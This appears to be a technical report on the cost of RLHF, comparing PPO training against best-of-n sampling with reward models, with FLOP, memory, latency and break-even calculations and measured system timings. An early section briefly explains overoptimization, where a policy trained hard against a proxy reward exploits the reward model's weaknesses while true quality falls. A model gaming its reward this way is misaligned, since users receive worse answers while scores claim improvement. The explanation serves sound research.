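# The cost of reinforcement learning from learned reward models, and best-of-n sampling as an alternative

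## Reward models, PPO and best-of-n sampling

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a family of methods for adjusting a language model to human preferences. People are shown pairs of answers and say which they prefer. Developers train a second model, the reward model, on these judgements to give new answers a numerical score. They then use the scores to improve the answers of the first model, called the policy.

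A reward model can be used to improve a policy's answers in two ways. Reinforcement learning changes the policy's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) is the algorithm that made this method known. Best-of-n sampling leaves the weights unchanged. The policy generates n answers to each question, and the user receives the one with the highest score. Both methods need a reward model, so the cost of building one is the same for both. With reinforcement learning, the developer pays a large sum for training and pays it again for each new set of preferences. Best-of-n sampling needs no training run but multiplies the cost of every answer. Anyone who already has a policy and a reward model therefore needs to know how many queries and how many different sets of preferences it takes for one method to become cheaper than the other, and whether the answers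 are equally good.

### How a language model generates an answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software draws one token at random according to those probabilities, appends it, and runs the model again on the longer text, until the draw produces a special token that marks the end. The probability of a whole answer y to a prompt x is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

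$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{t} \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

A three-token answer whose tokens had probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.9 has a probability of 0.18.

Every token requires another run of the model, so longer answers take more compute. Because tokens are sampled at random, the same prompt yields different answers, some better than others. Best-of-n sampling depends on this variation, because there would be nothing to choose from if the policy generated the same text every time.

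### Training a reward model from comparisons

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), explains that developers ask for comparisons because people find it easier to pick the better of two answers than to write a perfect one. In its running example, taken from a public dataset of human judgements, a user asked who the South African president is. One model answered "Jacob Zuma"; another named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that the information might be out of date. The user preferred the second answer.

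To turn many such pairs into a score, the standard method assumes that every answer has a hidden quality r, and that the probability of preferring one answer to another depends only on the difference between their qualities. This is the Bradley–Terry model, from 1952. With $y_w$ for the preferred answer and $y_l$ for the other,

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

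Training adjusts the reward model to maximise the probability of the observed choices, which means minimising the Bradley–Terry loss, $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$, averaged over all pairs.

Suppose that early in training the reward model gives the Ramaphosa answer 0.5 and the Zuma answer 1.5. The difference is −1, so the model gives the user's actual choice a probability of 0.27, and the loss is 1.31. If later training reverses the two scores, the probability rises to 0.73 and the loss falls to 0.31. Pairs in the wrong order also contribute more to the weight update, because the size of the loss's slope with respect to the score difference is one minus the probability, which is 0.73 in the first case and 0.27 in the second.

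Only differences between scores carry information, so adding ten points to both scores would change nothing. Best-of-n uses only the order of the scores for one prompt. PPO also uses their size, so stretching the scores would change the trained policy but not the best-of-n choices.

The reward model is usually a language model. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook with the same title as the survey, describes the common design, in which a small extra layer takes the model's internal state at the last token of the answer and outputs a single number. The best-documented early case is InstructGPT, the OpenAI model that preceded ChatGPT. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, had about 40 contractors rank answers to some 33,000 prompts. Each prompt had between four and nine answers, which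 gives 6 to 36 pairs per prompt. Their reward model had 6 billion parameters, although the largest policy had 175 billion.

Such a score is a proxy reward, a stand-in for the true reward, which is the quality the score is supposed to measure. When Ouyang and colleagues tested reward models on labelers whose judgements had not been used in training, the models predicted 69.6% of the choices correctly, against 72.4% for the labelers they had learned from. The training labelers agreed with each other only 72.6% of the time, so much of the error is disagreement between people. Still, the proxy differs from the true reward, and optimizing hard enough against the proxy can make the true reward fall, which is called overoptimization.

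Researchers therefore need a measure that does not come from the reward model being optimized. They usually use the win rate, the share of paired comparisons in which judges prefer one system's answer to another's; 50% means no difference. A win rate depends on which system is used for comparison. Labelers preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3, the model it started from, in 85% of comparisons, but in only 71% when GPT-3 got a prompt with worked examples.

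### The objective and one iteration of PPO

Reinforcement learning needs a precise statement of what to maximise. In RLHF it is usually this:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)\big]$$

The first term is the average proxy reward of the policy's answers. The second is a penalty for moving away from the reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, a frozen copy of the policy from before reinforcement learning. The penalty is β times the KL divergence, which is the average of $\log(\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x))$ over the policy's own answers, measured in nats. An answer whose probability has doubled contributes 0.69 nats. At β = 0.1, moving one nat further from the reference model improves the objective only if it raises the average proxy reward by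 more than 0.1 points.

Liu and colleagues note that without the penalty, the policy may drift far from its starting point and exploit weaknesses of the reward model. Ouyang and colleagues also tried a third term that rewards the policy for still predicting ordinary text well, because RLHF had made the policy worse on some public benchmarks.

PPO works towards this objective by repeating one cycle, often thousands of times. The policy first generates an answer, called a rollout, to each prompt in a batch. The reward model then assigns one score to each finished rollout, given its prompt.

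Next the reference model processes the same text, without generating anything, to compute the probability it would have given each token. The policy's log-probability for each token minus the reference model's, multiplied by β, is subtracted from that token's reward. This is a small deduction, or a small bonus where the policy has made the token less likely. The reward model's score is added to the last token's reward.

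One number at the end gives no information about which tokens earned it. That is the job of the critic, an additional model that predicts, before each token, how much reward the unfinished answer will still collect. Ouyang and colleagues started theirs from the weights of the reward model. The advantage of a token is the reward that actually followed minus the critic's prediction. Take a three-token answer with a score of 1.00 and β = 0.1:

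| Token | Log-probability gap | Token's reward | Reward from here on | Critic's prediction | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | −0.05 | 0.94 | 0.60 | +0.34 |
| 2 | −0.2 | +0.02 | 0.99 | 0.60 | +0.39 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 1.00 − 0.03 | 0.97 | 1.10 | −0.13 |

The first two tokens led to more reward than the critic predicted, so the update will make them more likely in that context. The third led to less, even though the answer as a whole scored well. Most real systems use a smoothed version of this calculation, called generalized advantage estimation, which reduces noise by blending the rewards that followed with the critic's later predictions.

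Finally, both trainable models change. For each token the policy maximises

$$\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t, 1-\varepsilon, 1+\varepsilon)\, A_t\big)$$

where $A_t$ is the advantage and $\rho_t$ is the token's new probability divided by its probability when the policy generated the rollout. The clipping stops any one batch from moving the policy too far. With ε = 0.2, a good token that has gone from a probability of 0.10 to 0.13 has a ratio of 1.3, and gets no further push from this batch. The critic's update is ordinary regression, which shrinks the squared error between its predictions and the rewards that followed. Then the cycle starts again with fresh rollouts from the changed policy.

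According to Lambert, developers commonly take one to four update steps per batch. With a single step, the ratio is still 1 at the update, so PPO's distinctive clipping has no effect and the KL penalty restrains the policy instead. PPO as described here uses four models (policy, reference model, reward model and critic) and trains the policy and the critic. Later algorithms drop the critic or the online loop.

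### Best-of-n sampling

Best-of-n sampling uses only the first two steps of that cycle, and uses them when a user asks something:

$$y^{*} = \arg\max_{y_1,\dots,y_n \sim \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}} r(x, y_i)$$

If the reward model scores four answers 0.7, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, the user sees the first. Best-of-n sampling does not change the model's weights, so each query needs its own n answers. These answers do not depend on one another, so a system can generate them in parallel. Lambert notes that "Pro" tiers of chat products, which do extra computation on a query, often use related techniques.

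Rejection-sampling fine-tuning is easy to confuse with best-of-n sampling, and some papers use the names loosely. It also generates several answers per prompt (10 to 30 or more in successful cases, according to Lambert) and selects the highest-scoring ones, but it does this on a fixed set of training prompts and then trains the policy to imitate the selected answers. Afterwards the policy generates only one answer per query, so the extra compute is used during training. From here on, "best-of-n" means only the procedure that leaves the weights unchanged.

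### Preference profiles

The objective contains one reward function r, which is based on somebody's preferences. A "preference profile" here means a particular set of preferences to satisfy. It may belong to one user or group, or be one weighting of several goals, such as 70% helpfulness and 30% caution. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure fits the model to the preferences of a specific group, mostly their labelers and researchers. Their project had two profiles, because labelers put helpfulness first when producing training data but put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation.

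A different profile means a different r, and so a different best policy. The best policy for the KL-penalised objective multiplies the reference model's probability for each answer by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales the results to sum to 1. For example, suppose a question has two possible answers, one brief and one thorough, which the reference model generates equally often. Profile A gives the brief answer 1 point and the thorough one 0, and profile B does the reverse. With β = 0.5, the best policy for A generates the brief answer 88% of the time. A reader with profile B would therefore get the answer they prefer 12% of the time, compared with 50% from the reference model.

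Best-of-4 on the untrained model, by contrast, finds the preferred answer for either reader about 94% of the time, because it fails only if all four samples are the wrong kind. Switching from A to B requires changing the scorer. Best-of-4 on the policy trained for A would find a thorough answer only about 40% of the time, so training for one profile also removes some of the variety that sampling for another would need.

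The example is extreme because its two readers disagree completely, whereas real profiles overlap. Labelers who had contributed nothing to InstructGPT's training data preferred its answers to GPT-3's at about the same rate as labelers who had contributed, which suggests that most people share much of what they want from an assistant. A policy trained on one profile fails other profiles only where they conflict with it, and how often they conflict has to be measured.

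### Graders and checkable rewards in 2026

Developers now have alternatives to the reward model that scores an answer with a single number, and some have stopped using it. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the Chinese developer DeepSeek's report on its model series, describes replacing it with a language model that grades answers against a written rubric. This grader is the policy itself, and reinforcement learning improves both its grading and its answers. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) describes NVIDIA's grader, which first reasons about the strengths and weaknesses of two answers, then gives each a helpfulness score and ranks them.

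Graders have become widespread, but the evidence that they score better than older reward models is mixed. DeepSeek reports superior performance from few human annotations, while Lambert writes that graders tend to trail older models on benchmarks built for reward models. Graders do have an advantage for anyone with many profiles. The grader in *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), another NVIDIA report, can judge by principles the developer writes, so it does not need retraining for each new principle. The policy still went through several rounds of RLHF. Graders are slower than older reward models because they generate text before scoring. NVIDIA's recipe for Nemotron-Cascade 2 compares all pairs of rollouts for a prompt, which means 28 comparisons for eight rollouts. These comparisons end when training does, but best-of-n with the same scheme would repeat them for every query.

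When a program can check the result, much reinforcement learning now uses no learned reward. The reward is 1 if the final answer to a mathematics problem matches the known answer, or if code passes its tests, and 0 otherwise. Some systems combine learned and program-checked rewards. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) uses rubrics that mix checkable criteria with fuzzy ones, and trains the grader against targets that a program can check.

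Checkable rewards are easier to use in training than in best-of-n sampling. A developer can choose training prompts that come with an answer key or tests, but users' questions usually have neither. Unless the user supplies tests, best-of-n must rely on an imperfect learned score, even for tasks on which the developer could have trained the policy against a checker.

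## Counting the computation: one training run against many samples

Training and sampling both run language models over text, so their computation can be compared in FLOPs, where one FLOP is a single addition or multiplication. In a small example project, every model has 7 billion parameters, and each prompt and each answer has 500 tokens. PPO trains once on each of 100,000 rollouts. This is close to real practice. In *OpenRLHF*, which describes an open-source training framework, Hu, Wu and colleagues (2024) report a PPO run with 80,000 prompts on a model of this size.

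### The cost of one token

In a forward pass, a model processes each token by multiplying each of its parameters by some number and adding the result to a running sum. That takes two FLOP per parameter, or about 2N FLOP per token for a model with N parameters. Training also needs a backward pass, which calculates how the loss would change if each parameter changed, and takes about twice as many FLOP as the forward pass. Training therefore takes about 6N FLOP per token.

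Both rules of thumb come from *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). They leave out most of the computation for attention, the operation that combines each token with the earlier ones, because it is small for short texts. The paper's formula for the omitted computation is 2 × layers × context length × width, in FLOP per token. A typical 7-billion-parameter model has 32 layers and a width of 4,096, so a 1,000-token context adds 0.26 billion FLOP to the 14 billion per token, less than 2%.

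Writing a token takes the same 2N operations as reading one, provided the software keeps a KV cache, which stores the intermediate results for all earlier tokens. Without a cache, the model has to reprocess the whole text for every new token. Some published figures assume there is no cache. In *Representation-based Reward Modeling for Efficient Safety Alignment of Large Language Model*, Deng, Bai and colleagues (2025) counted 256 full forward passes for each sampled answer. This is the main reason they estimated that a method that samples during training takes 688 times as much computation as supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate existing answers.

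### One PPO run

Each rollout in the example goes through six passes, all of them over 1,000 tokens:

| Pass | FLOP per token | FLOP per rollout |
|---|---|---|
| Policy generates the answer | 2N | $1.4 \times 10^{13}$ |
| Reward model scores it | 2N | $1.4 \times 10^{13}$ |
| Reference model computes its probabilities | 2N | $1.4 \times 10^{13}$ |
| Critic predicts the reward | 2N | $1.4 \times 10^{13}$ |
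| Update of the policy | 6N | $4.2 \times 10^{13}$ |
| Update of the critic | 6N | $4.2 \times 10^{13}$ |
| Total | 20N | $1.4 \times 10^{14}$ |

For 100,000 rollouts, the total is $1.4 \times 10^{19}$ FLOP. NVIDIA's A100, a widely used GPU, has a peak speed of 312 trillion FLOP per second, so one A100 would need about 12.5 hours at peak speed. No real system sustains that speed, so the actual time would be longer.

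Published counts of PPO's computation differ mostly because they include different passes. *Neural Thickets* (2026) counts 14N per token, which is 6N less than the example's 20N because it leaves out separate generation, the reward model and the critic's prediction before the update, at 2N each. *Unlocking the Critic* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) counts 18N, including 2N for generation. Its system has no reward model, because a program checks the answers, and no reference model, because there is no KL penalty. But it runs the policy over every finished rollout again before the update, to record the token probabilities used in PPO's ratio. Adding that pass to the example would bring the total to 22N, or 10% more. As Li and colleagues point out, a developer who makes only one update per batch can skip this pass, since the update's own forward pass computes the same numbers.

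The same ambiguity affects GRPO, a relative of PPO that has no critic. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) gives 10N per token, or 12N with the extra pass. *sGPO* (2026) also gives 10N for a method of this type, and adds that software overheads raise the effective computation. All these figures are lower bounds on the computation a real run uses.

### Memory

FLOP counts leave out memory, which determines the minimum number of GPUs a run needs. A model that only does forward passes takes 2 bytes per parameter in the usual 16-bit format, or 14 GB here. A model in training takes 16 bytes per parameter. *ZeRO* (2019), a paper on reducing this memory use, lists them: 2 for the weights, 2 for the gradients (the results of the backward pass) and 12 for Adam, the standard optimizer. Adam keeps a more precise copy of the weights and two running averages, at 4 bytes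 each.

The policy and the critic therefore need 112 GB each, and the two frozen models add 28 GB, for a total of 252 GB. The larger A100 has 80 GB. Best-of-n needs only the policy and the reward model, which take 28 GB together, plus the KV cache. *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (Chen, 2026) gives the cache of Mistral-7B, a model of about the right size, as 128 KB per token. The cache for a prompt and 16 answers then takes 1.1 GB, so everything fits on one GPU.

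The 252 GB also excludes activations, the intermediate results stored during training until the backward pass has used them, which can take up nearly as much memory as the models. In *Efficient RLHF*, Santacroce, Lu and colleagues (2023) estimated that PPO on all the weights of Llama 7B would need 220 GB on each of eight GPUs, including 112 GB for the models and 101 GB for activations, even with the optimizer's data split between the GPUs. They did not run it, citing its "extreme cost", and instead used LoRA, which trains small added matrices instead of the full weights, reducing the figure to 68 GB. Hu and colleagues moved the optimizer's data to the computer's ordinary memory. Someone with a single GPU and neither workaround can use best-of-n at this model size but cannot run PPO, regardless of the number of queries.

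### One best-of-n query and the break-even volume

Best-of-n generates n − 1 more answers than the trained policy, which generates only one, and it scores all n with the reward model. For n = 16, the policy can process the prompt once and reuse its cache for every answer, so the extra generation is 15 × 500 tokens at 14 billion FLOP each, or $1.05 \times 10^{14}$ FLOP. The reward model reads the prompt and answer, 1,000 tokens in total, 16 times, which takes $2.24 \times 10^{14}$ FLOP at the same rate per token. Best-of-16 therefore requires about $3.3 \times 10^{14}$ more FLOP per query than the trained policy.

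The break-even volume is the number of queries at which this added cost has used up as much computation as the training run:

$$Q^{*} = \frac{1.4 \times 10^{19}}{3.29 \times 10^{14}} \approx 43{,}000$$

An internal tool that gets 1,000 queries a day would reach it in about six weeks, and a service that gets a million a day would reach it in an hour.

More generally, let R be the number of rollouts, A the length of an answer and L the length of prompt and answer together. Then

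$$Q^{*} = \frac{20N \cdot L \cdot R}{2N\,[(n-1)A + nL]} = \frac{10\,L\,R}{(n-1)A + nL}$$

As long as all the models are the same size, the number of parameters cancels, so the break-even volume is the same for 7 billion parameters as for 700 billion. The volume is proportional to the number of rollouts, and at n = 16 each rollout adds 0.43 queries to it. Li and colleagues trained for 300 steps with 1,024 rollouts per step, and a run with that many rollouts would break even at about 131,000 queries.

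Scoring makes up two thirds of the computation for each query, because the reward model in the example is as large as the policy and processes the prompt again for every answer. The break-even volume rises to 62,500 if the reward model, like the policy, processes the prompt only once per query, and falls to 32,000 if neither model does.

The formula compares only computation and assumes that best-of-16 and the trained policy give equally good answers, which we can't establish by counting operations. If users would be just as happy with best-of-4, the formula should use 4 instead of 16. It also covers only one preference profile, since only that profile's queries help offset the computation used in its training run.

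### What moves the break-even volume

The table changes one assumption at a time:

| Case | Training (FLOP) | Added per query (FLOP) | Break-even volume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example, n = 16 | $1.4 \times 10^{19}$ | $3.3 \times 10^{14}$ | 43,000 |
| n = 4 | $1.4 \times 10^{19}$ | $7.7 \times 10^{13}$ | 180,000 |
| n = 64 | $1.4 \times 10^{19}$ | $1.3 \times 10^{15}$ | 10,000 |
| 2,000-token answers in training and in use | $3.5 \times 10^{19}$ | $9.8 \times 10^{14}$ | 36,000 |
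| 2,000-token answers in use only | $1.4 \times 10^{19}$ | $9.8 \times 10^{14}$ | 14,000 |
| Reward model and critic of 1 billion parameters | $8.0 \times 10^{18}$ | $1.4 \times 10^{14}$ | 58,000 |
| Four update passes per rollout | $3.9 \times 10^{19}$ | $3.3 \times 10^{14}$ | 120,000 |
| Ten full training runs | $1.4 \times 10^{20}$ | $3.3 \times 10^{14}$ | 430,000 |

Longer answers increase the compute needed for training rollouts as well as for best-of-n sampling, so answer length affects the comparison mainly when users want much longer answers than the policy produced in training.

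A smaller reward model reduces the computation needed for best-of-n, and also some of the computation needed for PPO if the critic starts as a copy of the reward model, as InstructGPT's did. If the critic stayed at 7 billion parameters while the reward model shrank to 1 billion, the break-even volume would be 93,000 instead of 58,000. If the policy were about 29 times the size of the reward model, as in InstructGPT, and everything else stayed as in the example, the break-even volume would be about 64,000.

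Update passes are easy to miscount. Hu and colleagues collected 1,024 rollouts at a time and split them into mini-batches of 128, which gives eight updates per batch, but each rollout went through the update only once, so the cost is that of a single pass. Going over the same rollouts again is what costs more: each further pass adds $8.4 \times 10^{13}$ FLOP per rollout, or 60% of the original total. (It may also let the developer collect fewer rollouts, which would offset some of this.)

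The last row is the hardest for a developer to predict. Li and colleagues describe failed earlier runs, with 2 to 16 updates per batch, in which the policy's answers either lost nearly all their variety or became more and more random. Their study of what makes training stable covers 74 runs. Santacroce and colleagues needed several attempts to find workable settings for one of their PPO variants. Few projects will pay for 74 full-length runs, and people usually stop a failing run early, but anyone who relies on the figure of 43,000 is assuming that the first attempt works.

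Best-of-n has only one number to tune, n. A developer can generate 64 answers to each of 1,000 test prompts, score them all, and use the same samples to calculate the result for every n up to 64. This takes $1.35 \times 10^{18}$ FLOP in the example, about a tenth of one training run.

How we count computation can change the result as much as any real change in the system. If generation had no cache, as in the calculation by Deng and colleagues, generating each answer would take about 375 times as much computation, and the break-even volume would drop to roughly 6,800.

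### Why generation takes longer than its FLOP count suggests

A GPU has to read a model's weights from memory before it can compute with them. To generate one token with a 7-billion-parameter model, it reads all 14 GB of weights and does 14 billion FLOP, or one FLOP per byte. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calculates that an A100, which reads 2 trillion bytes per second, needs 156 FLOP of work per byte to keep its arithmetic units busy. Generating a single answer provides only one FLOP per byte, so it uses about 0.6% of the chip's arithmetic capacity.

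In the example, fetching the weights takes 7 milliseconds per token, so generating a 500-token answer takes at least 3.5 seconds. When a model is given an existing 500-token text, it processes all the tokens together and fetches the weights once. The arithmetic is identical and takes 0.02 seconds at peak speed. The reward model can therefore score an answer much faster than the policy can write it.

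Real systems are slower still. Chen measured a 7-billion-parameter model generating one answer at a time on an H100, the A100's successor. If memory speed were the only limit, each token would have taken 3.93 milliseconds, but it took 14.83. Part of the gap came from launching many small operations one by one, and replaying them as a recorded sequence cut the time to 11.78 milliseconds.

The remedy is to generate many answers at once, because one reading of the weights then serves all of them. Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, gives the time per token for short texts on one GPU as

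$$t = \max\left(\frac{pN}{B},\; \frac{2N\,b}{C}\right)$$

where p is the number of bytes per parameter, B the memory speed in bytes per second, b the number of answers in the batch and C the arithmetic speed in FLOP per second. The first term is the time for reading the weights and the second the time for arithmetic. They are equal at b = pC/2B, which for an A100 and 16-bit weights is 156 answers. Below that number, another answer takes no extra time. The move from the A100 to the H100 raised the threshold further, according to *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026).

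How much best-of-n reduces a GPU's capacity for other work depends on how busy the GPU is. If the GPU is lightly used, 15 extra answers use capacity that would otherwise be idle. If its batches are already full, they displace 15 answers to other people, and the FLOP count is a fair guide to the capacity they take up.

Even in large batches, generating text is slower than reading it. On eight A100s, Li and colleagues took 181 seconds to generate a batch of rollouts and 43 seconds to run the policy over the same text in one forward pass. We can roughly correct the worked example by counting each generated token as 4.2 times as much computation as a token the model only reads. The total for the training run then rises by 16%, while the total for a best-of-16 query doubles, because generation makes up a much larger share of the query's computation. The break-even volume falls from 43,000 to about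 24,000.

Long answers also add memory traffic. For each new token, the GPU reads the KV cache of all the earlier ones, and each answer has its own cache, although all answers share the weights. Sadhukhan, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Kinetics* that this makes FLOP counts misleading for best-of-n. They convert memory traffic into equivalent FLOP by multiplying the bytes read by the number of FLOP the chip could do in the time it takes to read one byte, and they let the n answers share each read of the prompt's cache. With Mistral-7B's cache and an A100, reading an answer's own cache adds about 37% to the equivalent FLOP needed to generate 500 tokens. At 5,000 tokens, which is ordinary for a model that reasons at length before answering, it adds 365%. Training rollouts of that length need the same extra reading, but generation is again the smaller part of training. For 5,000-token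 answers in both training and use, including cache traffic therefore lowers the break-even volume from 34,000 to 18,000.

### Waiting time

A best-of-16 query in the example takes about 24 times as much computation as a single answer. The GPU can generate the 16 answers in parallel, so the user does not wait 24 times as long. The wait depends on how long the slowest answer takes, as *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking* (2025) notes, and on how long the scoring takes afterward.

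If answer lengths are spread evenly between 250 and 750 tokens, one answer averages 500 tokens, but the longest of 16 averages about 720. At 7 milliseconds per token, generating the longest takes 5.0 seconds instead of 3.5. The reward model then needs at least 0.7 seconds to read 16 prompts and answers. The total is 5.8 seconds, or about 1.6 times the wait for one answer, on an otherwise idle A100 running as fast as its hardware allows. *Sampling-Efficient Test-Time Scaling* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) timed best-of-n on an 8-billion-parameter model and also found that parallel samples took longer than a single one, and that a reward model added to the delay.

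For a chat product, the difference is larger than the 1.6 figure. Such products usually display an answer while the model is writing it, so the user can start reading almost at once. Best-of-n can't display anything until the reward model has scored every answer. A trained policy can still display its answer as it writes, but nobody sees an improvement until the training run finishes.

Parallel sampling is quick compared with other ways of using more computation on a query. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Faster and Better LLMs via Latency-Aware Test-Time Scaling*, gave a 32-billion-parameter model mathematics problems and either made it reason for longer or had it write several answers in parallel and took a majority vote. Longer reasoning made better use of a fixed number of tokens, but the parallel answers reached the same accuracy up to 1.6 times faster.

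## Where the time goes in measured PPO systems

Shen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *NeMo-Aligner*, timed PPO on Llama 3.1 405B, the largest open model of its day, using NVIDIA's training toolkit of that name. The critic was the same size as the policy. The system had 1,008 H100 GPUs and processed 128 rollouts per step, where a step is one full cycle of generating, scoring and updating. A step took 164.6 seconds:

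| Part of the step | Seconds | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Generating the answers | 140.1 | 85% |
| Computing token probabilities for the finished answers | 17.2 | 10% |
| Updating the weights | 5.6 | 3% |
| Loading the new weights into the generation software | 0.7 | under 1% |
| Waiting for the critic | 0.3 | under 1% |

Holding 1,008 GPUs for 164.6 seconds uses about 46 GPU-hours, or 0.36 GPU-hours per rollout.

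That is far more time than the arithmetic requires. The answers averaged 916 tokens. Generating 128 of them takes 2 FLOP per parameter per token, or about $9.5 \times 10^{16}$ FLOP, which 1,008 H100s could do in about 0.1 seconds at peak speed. The scoring and updating passes bring the total in the worked example to 20 FLOP per parameter per token, so the whole step would take about one second at that speed. The step took longer partly because the batch was small. The system ran four copies of the policy, so each copy generated only 32 answers at a time, far too few to keep a GPU's arithmetic units busy. Each copy was also split across 21 machines, and every token had to pass through all of them in turn.

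The same toolkit used much less compute per rollout with a 70-billion-parameter policy and critic. A step of 128 rollouts took 53.7 seconds on 96 H100s, or 0.011 GPU-hours per rollout. The 405B run used 32 times as much per rollout. Its model was 5.8 times as large and its answers were 2.6 times as long, which together account for a factor of 15. Most of the remaining factor of two probably comes from spreading generation over many machines, which Shen and colleagues planned to optimize.

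### Generation's share of a step

Other measurements also find that generation is usually the longest stage, but its share of the time varies a lot. Hu and colleagues profiled PPO on Llama 2 7B and found that generation took 80% of the time. They designed their framework, OpenRLHF, to address this problem. In their timings of OpenRLHF with vLLM, a dedicated generation engine, generation takes between 47% and 61% of the time.

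*HybridFlow* (Sheng, Wu and colleagues, 2024) compared four systems on up to 128 A100s. Generation took up to 81% of a step in an early version of NeMo-Aligner that had no KV cache. In the paper's own system, also called HybridFlow, generation and the policy's update together took 59%. *RLHFSpec* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) put generation at more than 68% with Llama 3.1 8B on eight L40S GPUs.

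Two measurements come from newer training setups. *Learning as Reasoning Unfolds* (2026) reports a share of at least 50% for GRPO, which has no critic to train. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, cites earlier figures of roughly 70%, 85% and, for long outputs, over 90%. Its own tests gave 49% on ordinary workloads and 58% on long reasoning.

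| Measurement | Model | GPUs | Generation's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shen and colleagues, 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B | 1,008 H100 | 85% |
| Shen and colleagues, 2024 | Llama 3 70B | 96 H100 | 67% |
| Hu and colleagues, 2024, OpenRLHF | Llama 2 7B | 16 A800 | 56% |
| Hu and colleagues, 2024, OpenRLHF | Llama 2 70B | 32 A800 | 50% |
| Hu and colleagues, 2024, DeepSpeed-Chat | Llama 2 70B | 32 A800 | 33% |
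| Wang and colleagues, 2025 | Llama 3.1 8B | 8 L40S | over 68% |
| *Learning as Reasoning Unfolds*, 2026 | Qwen2.5 1.5B | 4 A40 | at least 50% |

A system can spend a low share of its time on generation and still generate slowly. DeepSpeed-Chat, an older framework from Microsoft, took 3,473 seconds to generate answers to 1,024 prompts with the 70B model, while OpenRLHF took 2,253. DeepSpeed-Chat's share is lower only because its other stages were slower than OpenRLHF's by an even larger factor. The share also changes with the number of machines. When Shen and colleagues raised the batch to 1,024 rollouts and went from 192 GPUs to 768, generation fell from 69% of the step to 53%. The step became 3.35 times as fast on four times as many GPUs, so each rollout used about 20% more GPU time.

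Best-of-n repeats generation, the slowest part of a PPO step, but skips the update, so the share of time spent on generation affects which method is faster overall. Suppose a developer serves users on the training system at the same generation speed. If generation takes half of each PPO step, the 15 extra answers in a best-of-16 query take as long as 7.5 training rollouts. A PPO run of 100,000 rollouts then breaks even with best-of-16 after about 13,000 queries, and counting the time for scoring would lower that number. If generation takes 85% of each step, as in the 405B run, the break-even point is about 7,800 queries. In the worked example, which counted FLOPs instead of time, it was 43,000.

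A real service should do better than this because it can fill each slot with a new query as soon as an answer finishes, which a PPO step can't do with its fixed set of prompts. So although the measured shares suggest a lower break-even volume than the FLOP count does, 7,800 is probably too low for a well-run service.

### Why GPUs sit idle

Decoding is sequential and limited by memory speed, so it leaves most of a GPU's arithmetic capacity unused. *OPPO* (Yan, Yu and colleagues, 2025) reports utilization below 40% during generation on A40, A100 and H200 GPUs, and higher utilization during scoring and training.

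Long answers make this worse. In a million real chatbot conversations that Wang and colleagues examined, the median answer had 378 tokens, but one in twenty had more than 1,373. The update has to wait until every answer in the batch is finished. Near the end of that wait, a GPU that started with dozens of answers may be generating only one or two.

Wang and colleagues give an example with two copies of a policy. The first had 24 unfinished answers and generated 1,453 tokens per second, while the second had one answer left and generated 103. Moving five answers from the first copy to the second raised the total from 1,556 to 2,180 tokens per second, because the first copy hardly slowed down.

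Each stage also has to wait for the one before it. The reward model needs finished answers, the update needs scores, and the next round of generation needs the updated policy. If a developer gives each model its own GPUs, many of them are idle for part of the step. In one layout that Sheng and colleagues describe, the policy's and critic's GPUs are idle a third of the time. The alternative is to run all the models on the same GPUs, one after another. According to *Accelerating Long-Tail Generation in Synchronous RLHF Training via Adaptive Tensor Parallelism* (2026), mainstream frameworks do this because it reduces data movement between stages. In tests by Sheng and colleagues, sharing GPUs was fastest on 16 to 64 GPUs, and separate groups were often fastest on larger clusters.

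Finally, the system has to move and rearrange the policy's weights at every step, because training works best with the model split into many pieces, and generation with fewer pieces and more copies. For a 70B policy this means transferring 140 GB. Sheng and colleagues say that the transfer can take up to 36.4% of a step when the two stages use different GPUs. Hu and colleagues measured only 2.5% for a 70B model, so the share depends heavily on the network and on how long the rest of the step takes.

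### Memory and batch size

Memory affects a run's speed as well as the number of GPUs it needs, because spare memory lets a system generate more answers at once. Santacroce and colleagues showed this in 2023 with Llama 7B on 80 GB A100s. Their method, Hydra-PPO, keeps one copy of the base model and adds two small sets of LoRA weights, one for the policy and one for the critic. With both sets switched off, the same model serves as the reference model and the reward model. A variant, Joined Hydra-PPO, uses a single set for both policy and critic.

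| Method | Batch size | Models (GB) | Activations (GB) | Total memory (GB) | Inference per sample (s) | Update per sample (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO on all weights (estimate) | 1 | 111.8 | 101.3 | 220 | – | – |
| PPO with LoRA | 1 | 53.2 | 12.5 | 68.0 | 17.23 | 1.52 |
| Hydra-PPO | 4 | 15.9 | 52.8 | 71.1 | 4.88 | 1.59 |
| Joined Hydra-PPO | 4 | 14.3 | 51.4 | 67.9 | 4.63 | 0.38 |

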